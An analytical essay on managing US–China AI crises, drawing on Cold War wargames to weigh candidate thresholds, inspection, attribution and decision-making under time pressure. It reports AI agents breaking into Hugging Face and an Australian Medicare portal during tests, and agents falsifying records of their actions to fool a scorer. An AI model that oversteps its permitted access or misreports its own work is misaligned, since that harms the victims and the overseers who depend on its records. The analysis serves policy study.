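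The historical record fits the theory. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled the novelist C. P. Snow's 1960 warning that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty unless the nuclear powers drastically disarmed. Schelling allowed that luck might explain why no such war happened, but fear of retaliation would explain it too.

The games give the theory mixed support. The players in DETEX refused to use small nuclear weapons even though the designers tried to tempt them, which is what we would expect if the line against nuclear use rests on convention. But players in the games Pauly studied almost never mentioned precedent. They may have taken the line for granted or respected it for more practical reasons.

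### Five candidate lines for AI

Governments could try to draw a line at several points in the development and use of AI. None of the obvious candidates does well on all of these tests:

| Candidate | Is there one clear point? | Can a rival see the crossing? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only a round number | Partly, from chips and power | Better methods need less compute |
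| Automated AI research | No | Hardly at all | The change is gradual and internal |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Sometimes not even the victim can | States already tolerate a lot of spying |
| Military use | Only for narrow uses, such as nuclear launch | Rarely | The difference may lie in software |
| Public release | Yes | Yes | The abilities exist before release |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the most popular candidate for a threshold because it can be stated as a number. Players in Schelling's game win by choosing the same answer, but lawmakers have already chosen different compute thresholds, though at different times and for somewhat different purposes. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while a California law passed in 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

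A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to a different level of ability each year. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then in a little over three years a developer could do with 10²⁵ operations what takes 10²⁶ today. A threshold low enough to matter by then might seem far too strict if it were set today.

Visibility is only partly better. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A rival could photograph the site and estimate its power use throughout that time without knowing whether the chips were training one large model or answering customers' questions.

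Automated AI research is probably the most important candidate, since it could turn the short lead that Hendrycks and Khoja worry about into a decisive one. But the simplest limit, no AI in AI research, is no longer available, because developers already use it there. The other simple limit would be to always keep some people involved, but by the time a developer crossed it, it might be too late to respond. Any limit between the two raises the same questions as "some nuclears", because there is no obvious reason to let AI do half the research but not 60 percent.

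Stealing a rival's model weights, the event that opens the AI 2027 exercise, is a single act like crossing a border, but the thief wants to keep it secret and the victim may discover it months later or never. Governments have also long tolerated espionage. They expel diplomats or prosecute spies, but they rarely treat the theft of a design as an act of war. Washington could announce that it would treat the theft of model weights differently, but Beijing would have little reason to believe this until Washington had responded to a theft much more strongly than usual.

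A complete ban on military AI is unachievable because armed forces already use it widely, but a narrower rule might work. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule comes closer to Schelling's idea than the other candidates because it is simple and both governments have publicly recognized it. However, neither side can easily check the other's compliance, because an automated command system might look the same from outside as one controlled by people. The rule also does not address the race to build AGI.

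A model's release would be a poor threshold, even though everyone can see it, because rivals could build anything they liked in secret without crossing it. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future frontier models for internal use because they think releasing them would be too dangerous. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

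The old thresholds would still apply in an AI crisis. A missile fired at another country's data center would cross a border, and everyone would recognize that as an attack. But those thresholds come very late in an escalation. Across the wide range of acts between ordinary espionage and a missile strike, each government would have to guess which one the other would find intolerable.

### Could inspectors help to build a line?

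Schelling's point about the test ban implies that governments can create agreed thresholds where none exist. Audits and inspections could help by letting both sides see the same evidence. American fears about Soviet missiles eased once satellites could count them. Satellites can't measure a model's abilities, so AI would need inspectors with access to chips, records or the models themselves.

Schelling also explained how inspection changes in a crisis. In ordinary times, inspectors mostly look for signs of cheating and gain confidence slowly as they fail to find any. A government trying to stop an accidental war needs to see quickly what the other side is doing, and the other side may badly want to show it. Radar that lets a government prove its bombers are turning back is much easier to design than radar that would always catch bombers trying to sneak past, because the pilots can deliberately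 fly where the radar will see them.

After the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet crews at sea pulled back the covers on their deck cargo so that Americans could count the missiles being shipped home.

Schelling therefore recommended building more inspection capacity than an agreement needed. Inspectors sent to monitor a test ban would already have transport, communications and some trust when a crisis came. The same argument applies to AI. If the United States and China had meters and inspectors at each other's largest data centers, a government accused of a secret training run could shut down the suspected data center while the other side's inspectors watched its power use fall.

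This would work better for stopping a training run than for proving that a dangerous model doesn't exist. Training the largest models takes many chips in a few places, but a finished model can be copied to other computers. A laboratory could prove that its AI breaks a certain code by reading a message the other side had encrypted. Rivals will mostly want proof that the AI can't do such things, and the laboratory has no comparable way to provide it.

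Inspection could also give away the secrets it was supposed to protect. An inspector who reads an AI company's training code might learn enough to copy its methods, whereas counting missiles reveals little about how to build one. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by testing what a model does without seeing how the company made it. The joint statement on cryptography shows that companies can reveal a result and keep the method secret, though competitors can still learn from the result where to look.

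The United States already has some of the people it would need. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased American models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. These reviews could find dangerous abilities before release, but while they stay secret, they can't reassure Beijing or establish a threshold that both countries recognize. Publishing the tests' general criteria would help without revealing the models' secrets. OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Mills reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, strongly endorsed them. A common limit would give inspectors something definite to check, although American companies' promises would not bind Chinese ones.

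CSIS recommends a different starting point for arms control, in which nuclear rivals agree on rules about attacking the computers that support each other's military decisions and practice crises together in unofficial exercises. Such an agreement could identify targets that both sides already have a reason to spare, though it would not limit AI progress.

Officials could also try Schelling's prize test at one of these exercises. American and Chinese participants would each write down, without conferring, the one act involving AI they think the other country would never tolerate. If most of the answers matched, the two governments would have a plausible threshold to strengthen. If the answers varied widely, each government would at least know that it could not count on the other to recognize the same threshold.

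## Deniable acts and the problem of knowing who did it

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed that neither would tolerate a certain act, each would still have to work out who had committed it. Players in Cold War games seldom had this problem, because they usually knew which government had made a move. An attack through software can look like a fault, a crime or an AI acting on its own. In two break-ins during 2026, the victims learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible only after OpenAI itself had found out.

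### Moves with a name on them

Every military action in RAND's European games came with a note, but even without one, a division crossing a border could belong to only one army. The format narrowed the possibilities further, because unexplained events nearly always came from either the other team or Control.

The games allowed some covert moves. The RAND mathematicians' game included subversion, and Proud Prophet included a biological attack on Bonn that NATO could not attribute at first. A government can also know who is responsible and still be unable to convince anyone else. In the SIGMA games, for example, Blue had little doubt that Hanoi was helping the Viet Cong but might have had trouble proving it.

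### When sabotage looks like a fault

AI training often breaks down without sabotage. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. A saboteur who caused a few more stoppages might escape notice. That would suit a government that only wanted to delay a rival. But if the government meant the sabotage as a warning, as the MAIM proposal requires, the target would miss it. The government might then mistake the lack of a reaction for defiance and escalate.

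The target may also blame the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and their mentor in Israel. Attackers can also plant false evidence. The Russian hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics left code that pointed to North Korea.

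A frightened government may even see an attack where there was none. Suppose a developer suffers 400 ordinary faults and four acts of sabotage. Its investigators flag 90 percent of the sabotage but also mistake 5 percent of the ordinary faults for sabotage. They will raise about 24 alarms, 20 of them false. If a rival then publicly threatens sabotage, the investigators will probably become quicker to suspect it. They might catch an act they would otherwise have missed, but they would also raise many more false alarms.

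### A secret way into the enemy's nuclear command

Fear of a hidden attack might push leaders to act before anything has gone wrong. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), using a game with 115 teams of four to six players. About 70 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbor took over the region. In the second, it invaded the rest of the country and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen actions. They had no live opponent, which made their plans easier to compare.

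The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an "exploit", a secret way into the neighbor's nuclear command system that would probably block launches for a time. Teams in the second had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbor had a similar way into their system. The third group had both, and the fourth had neither.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
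|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit, which is unlikely to be luck. The percentages imply that about nine teams launched. If the exploit made no difference, all nine would have had one only about one time in 500. The gap in alerts in the first scenario is much weaker evidence, because it comes to only six or seven teams.

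Schneider and colleagues conclude that the exploit made teams overconfident and encouraged wider attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces. Players who had only a vulnerability were often more cautious, and about half or more said it had restrained their use of nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would launch. This restraint is fragile because a government can respond to a vulnerability by letting lower commanders or automated systems launch without its approval. Schneider and colleagues found that vulnerabilities encouraged both kinds of delegation, which would make a nuclear accident more likely.

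The game is little help in understanding blame, since the players knew who their enemy was and no player's system failed without explanation. But it suggests that a government with a secret way into a rival's systems may be more dangerous than one that fears a break-in. In an AI crisis, the more dangerous government could be one that is confident it can disable a rival's data centers before the rival can respond.

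### Who owns the agents, and did anyone mean it?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise deals more directly with the problem of blame, because its players had to choose a response without knowing who was responsible. They wanted to know who owned the attacking AI agents and whether the attack was an accident. Identifying an army usually answered both questions in a Cold War game, but a Chinese company's agents could attack American water systems without anyone in China intending it.

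According to Smith and colleagues, players thought the government would need outside help to find the answers. Many pointed out that most AI experts work for private companies and that much of the evidence would be on networks the government does not own.

RAND confirmed the culprit in the second turn, so the players never had to decide whether to believe a foreign government that called the attack an accident. A future run could require that decision by replacing the confirmation with such a claim from Beijing.

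### Five days in July

Hugging Face had to investigate without any such confirmation. Over the weekend of July 11, 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into its systems. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had used AI to separate real damage from decoys within hours. (The commercial models it tried first had refused to help because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.) But Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

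OpenAI also did not know at first that its models had carried out the attack. The company's technical report says that on July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tools detected unusual activity linked to one of its tests, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and in its own investigation it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers on July 21.

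The motive took longer to establish. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had wanted the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Even these records were not entirely reliable, because in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of what they had done, using a technique they had developed to fool the scorer.

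Innocent parties also came under suspicion. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had to correct its account on July 30 to make clear that the test's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's use of it.

If the victim had been a Chinese government platform, its investigators would have found an American company's server name in the evidence. Had Beijing asked Washington about it on July 17, American officials could have honestly denied any involvement, because even OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible. When OpenAI confessed four days later, the denial would have looked like a lie.

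Beijing might also have refused to help settle the question. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing stolen credentials, but a Chinese ministry would be very unlikely to send an American company a list of its stolen keys. Hugging Face also gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent". Chinese officials would more likely have asked why OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards, and whether the "test" was really an intelligence operation.

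### The breach in Australia

At Hugging Face the victim at least knew that someone had broken in. Australia's government seems not to have noticed that an OpenAI agent had entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages:

- **June 19:** An agent researching medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
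- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later.
- **September 15:** The agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
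- **September 19:** The prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back.

If the portal had belonged to a rival state, much would have depended on who discovered the breach first. A rival that discovered the breach on its own would probably have treated it as ordinary spying, though the test file would have been more worrying. The explanation that the agent was researching medical spending, though true, would have sounded like a poor cover story. OpenAI's silence from August 12 to September 10 would have looked like concealment.

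OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, even though Australia is a close American ally and OpenAI was trying to confess. Plans to manage a crisis by sending messages also need to allow for such delays.

### The case for leaving things unsaid

Uncertainty about who did something can also help keep the peace. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings against American pilots. American officials knew but kept quiet, partly because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. In 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Khrushchev suggested that Eisenhower might not have known about the flight. Eisenhower accepted responsibility, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterward.

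Research on computer attacks gives this view some support. Schneider and colleagues reviewed case studies, experiments and games, and found little or no evidence that cyber operations had made crises more violent. Some of the scholars they cite think uncertainty about such operations encourages restraint.

AI also provides a new excuse. A government caught sabotaging a rival could say that an AI agent had malfunctioned, and the rival could accept this without believing it. They would then avoid a public clash without either having to admit backing down.

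But silence worked in Korea because both governments knew who was flying the planes and hid it only from the public. A government whose AI project has just failed may not know whether it was attacked, and an AI company may not know what its own agents have done. Secrets are also harder to keep when the victims are private companies. Hugging Face, for example, announced its break-in within days. And if governments routinely accept malfunction as an excuse, sabotage becomes safer to attempt.

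### The American–Chinese incident channel

The best arrangement would therefore let governments privately find out who was responsible without accusing each other in public. The United States and China took a step in this direction in September 2026. On September 20, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than a week later, both governments announced that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

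Bessent has said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

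A channel for warnings would not have helped in the first days after the Hugging Face attack, because a government can't report an incident that its own company has not discovered. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the breach at least four weeks before it told the agency. So the channel will work only as fast as companies report to their own governments.

It would be more useful if the victim could also ask questions. A government could describe an intrusion and ask the other country whether the intruder came from there. The other country would then have an agreed time, perhaps 48 hours, to have its AI companies search their records. The victim could avoid revealing its stolen credentials by sending a hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the credential that can't practically be reversed. The companies would compute hashes the same way for any credentials their agents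 had collected and look for a match.

A government that had ordered the attack could still lie about the results or call the attack an accident. A government's account would be more believable if it also gave something up. OpenAI shut down the main model involved and let outside researchers read its agents' records. Offering Chinese investigators the same access would reveal a great deal about an unreleased American model, so Washington would need to decide before a crisis how much it was willing to show.

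## Time pressure, surprise and the quality of decisions

Washington should decide before a crisis begins how much to show Beijing, because people tend to make worse decisions under pressure. They see fewer options and compare them less carefully. These findings apply mainly to a crisis that gives officials days to respond. An AI crisis could also build over months, or move too fast for officials to convene. Haste doesn't always lead to escalation, and waiting has sometimes made things worse.

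### What pressure does to a decision

*Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* (Mandel 1977) defined a crisis as a situation that threatens important national goals, leaves little time to decide and surprises policy makers. Mandel, a political scientist, had run two games at the CIA as a summer intern.

Some evidence on pressure comes from real leaders. The political scientist Ole Holsti studied the messages that European governments wrote in the weeks before the First World War. As tension rose, leaders increasingly described their own choices as forced and their enemies' as free. A leader who believes this will expect the other side to back down.

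The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the idea that leaders lost control in 1914. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) reports his argument that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of stressful negotiation. If he is right, some of the talk about having no choice may have been an excuse. Other scholars contest his reading.

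Experiments can test whether stress worsens decisions or is only an excuse for bad ones. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems and threatened some of the students with electric shocks. Those threatened more often answered before looking at all the options, and they looked through them less systematically. The problems were much simpler than a foreign policy crisis, but stress may also have affected the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* in July 1988. With only minutes to decide, the crew reported that an approaching aircraft was descending toward the ship, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing. The captain shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress had led the crew to distort the data without realizing it.

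The Cold War games are weaker evidence. In RAND's European games, Blue gave up on small steps before learning much about Red, and some plans were out of date before anyone could use them. In Proud Prophet, Weinberger followed NATO's existing strategy to its last stage. But the design of those games explains part of this behavior. In most games the game clock also stopped while players argued, so they had more time to think than they would have had in the scenario.

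Mandel found that playing a game improved decision making. He used games from RAND and MIT, his own CIA games, and student games at Yale that replicated one of them. He counted features of the players' decision making in each period of a game and tested whether they changed. He had expected improvement because he blamed poor crisis decisions mainly on the setting in which officials normally work. He thought their beliefs about other countries were more deeply rooted, so he expected games to reveal those beliefs but not correct them.

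Some of the improvement may have come from practice, as players settled into their roles. But if Mandel was right about the cause, his finding is a reason to distrust games as a measure of performance under pressure, because a game gives officials several protected hours with colleagues from other agencies and a real crisis may not.

Mandel also concluded that professional players may not always be necessary, because the student games gave similar results. That seems to conflict with Pauly's finding that officials were much more cautious than students about nuclear weapons. Both could be right if the two groups reach decisions in similar ways but differ in what they are willing to do.

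### Why games rarely surprise their players

Players in a crisis game know in advance that a crisis is coming. They have set aside time for it and read the briefing, and they can guess that the second move will be worse than the first. The Hoover Institution (2023) asked players in one of its games to respect the rules even if parts of the game seemed "counterintuitive or unrealistic". Designers can still surprise players with the particular events of the crisis.

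A real crisis may begin while the official who knows most about it is asleep or on a plane. Other officials may spend the first hours arguing about whether it is a crisis at all. Players in a game skip that argument because they know from the invitation that they will be dealing with a crisis.

On November 9, 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live computers of the American missile warning system and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. The officers on duty were surprised in a way that no game could reproduce, but they checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

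Designers could get closer to real surprise by calling officials in without notice, or by starting a crisis halfway through an exercise on a routine subject. But a drill that convinces its players might also convince outsiders that the crisis is real, as Able Archer may have done.

### A capability that grows over months

AI can lead a growing share of AI research for months without forcing officials to decide anything. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90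 percent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

Anthropic built the estimate from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records in July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so the estimate relies on Anthropic's models to grade Anthropic's models. The measure can also jump when abilities improve smoothly. If Claude was already collaborating on most tasks, a modest improvement could have moved many of them from "collaborates" to "leads" almost at once.

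The effect on the pace of research seems much smaller than the rise from 1 to 26 percent suggests. After studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

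At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. METR's range implies that it takes between about four and eleven months. A government that wrote a plan in February for the AI it expected the following February might have needed it by August. RAND's players had the same problem in the Central Front Exercise.

The findings on stress hardly apply here, because nobody is short of time in any particular week. Vietnam is a closer parallel. Washington increased its commitment there through a series of decisions, few of which looked decisive. Officials watching AI could similarly keep postponing a choice because each month's change is small.

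More frequent reviews would help only if officials had reliable evidence to review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

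### A discovery that leaves days to respond

Governments may also learn suddenly about an ability that already exists. Anthropic sets an "early warning threshold" for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That judgment became public in November 2026, sixteen weeks after July 15.

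If a rival government received such news about a more dangerous ability, it would face all three parts of Mandel's definition, so the findings about stress best fit a sudden discovery. Officials would probably consider few options and turn to existing plans, perhaps for sanctions or a war over Taiwan. They might also rely on their existing beliefs about AGI, as the players in RAND's Two Moonshots did.

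Kennedy learned about the missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962, and did not announce the discovery until October 22. His advisers used those days to compare an air strike with a blockade. They could wait because Moscow did not know what Washington had found and not all of the missiles were ready. A government that discovers a rival's AI breakthrough may get a similar period of secrecy, but it will find it harder to judge how long it can safely wait. Photographs showed how far the launch sites had progressed, whereas an AI system may already be in use by the time the government learns of it.

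### Systems that act before officials can meet

Some AI systems already act too fast for people to check each decision. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated system screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 in total, or roughly one every two minutes. IT之家 reports that a second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, about 50 of which go to a person.

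Cold War games offer little guidance for a crisis that unfolds in seconds, because Control waited for each team to finish its move. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), the arms control scholar Stephen Herzog describes an AI system that reacts to a failed American missile launch by ordering a submarine near China's coast to fire instead. China would then have seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear. Herzog worries that both sides would lose time for "interpretation" and "signaling".

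Analysts compare this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes. A five-second pause on one exchange helped stop the fall in stock-index futures, although many individual shares, which traded elsewhere, kept falling. Nobody has the authority to halt two rival militaries as that exchange could halt its own market, so the militaries would have to agree on a pause beforehand.

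Keating also describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which Kennedy programs the Navy's ships to fire on any vessel that runs the blockade of Cuba. The threat would have been very believable, but the program might have fired on the Soviet tanker that Kennedy chose to let through.

### A misfire near Taiwan

The Hoover Institution has tested how people respond after an automated weapon makes a mistake. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) records a game that ran from August 2023 to November 2024. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the original account of the results and analyzes the play of 214 national security experts in 48 teams.

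Each team advised the American president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. In the first move, players chose a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training.

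In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Whether China then tried to escalate or wanted to preserve the status quo was again set at random.

China's posture affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The result for accuracy is surprising and may partly reflect the small number of teams. If half the teams had the more accurate weapon, the two halves would have had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points in how often they chose an action for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

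Teams were also fairly consistent between moves. Of the teams that made an aggressive first move, 94 percent were aggressive in the second, compared with 65 percent of those whose first move aimed at de-escalation. The second scenario was the same whatever a team did first, so events set off by early aggression can't explain the gap. Some teams were probably more aggressive throughout.

Keating played a later version in Washington in the autumn of 2025, this time as a Chinese military leader. Players had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defenses of all their ships and had been 95 percent accurate in tests. If that meant it misjudged 5 percent of harmless ships, it would misjudge 20 out of 400. Every group required a person to approve each shot and kept that rule as the crisis worsened. In the scenario, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans.

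The players' insistence on human approval is useful evidence that experts are reluctant to give up control. But the misfire was scripted, so the game can't show how often a real approval rule would fail. The game also doesn't test a fight at machine speed, because the players discussed the misfire after it was over.

It does fit the research that Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott discuss in the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues. They argue that an accident doesn't start a nuclear war by itself, because leaders still choose how to respond. Iran's leaders did not start a war with the United States over the airliner, and two weeks later they accepted a cease-fire in their war with Iraq. Pauly and McDermott add that people differ greatly in how well they control their emotions under stress, so a game with one set of players is a poor guide to how a particular president would act.

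### When waiting is the greater danger

Speed is a danger in these examples. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government will let machines decide on a nuclear launch, but it lists machine speed among the ways AI makes people more likely to choose war. However, speed does not always favor escalation.

Time pressure can also make people more cautious. In a 1981 experiment with gambles, Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz found that people under the greatest time pressure took fewer risks and paid more attention to possible losses. The stakes were small, and leaders may see inaction as the greater risk, but the result shows that haste does not always make people reckless.

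Another game supports the same conclusion. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a December 2023 version of the Stanford game. A human team acted early and sometimes aggressively, and China backed down. An AI playing the same role was more defensive, and China invaded. The evidence is thin because it comes from one event and depends on how the game's China responded to firmness. RAND's Red teams often matched a firm move instead of retreating.

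The October 1973 war is a stronger case. Israel's intelligence service thought an attack unlikely, and the government ordered a large mobilization only on the morning of October 6, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Reservists had to rush to fronts where Israeli forces were already in trouble. An official who was present later said that Defense Minister Moshe Dayan soon suggested preparing nuclear weapons for a possible demonstration, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Mobilizing earlier might not have prevented the war, but it would probably have made the first days less desperate.

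Waiting makes sense when a government expects to learn something useful and will still have its options afterward. Kennedy's delays over Cuba met both conditions fairly well. When Israel delayed, it lost time that it could not recover. Waiting for better evidence about automated AI research carries a similar risk, because limits on training a model are no use once the model exists.

How fast a government acts also matters less than what it does. OpenAI could have told Australia about the Medicare breach weeks earlier without provoking anyone. Since the 1980s, warships have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because sailors can't react in time. A government could allow these guns but forbid automatic attacks on the ship that fired the missile, which would leave its leaders time to decide whether to fire back.
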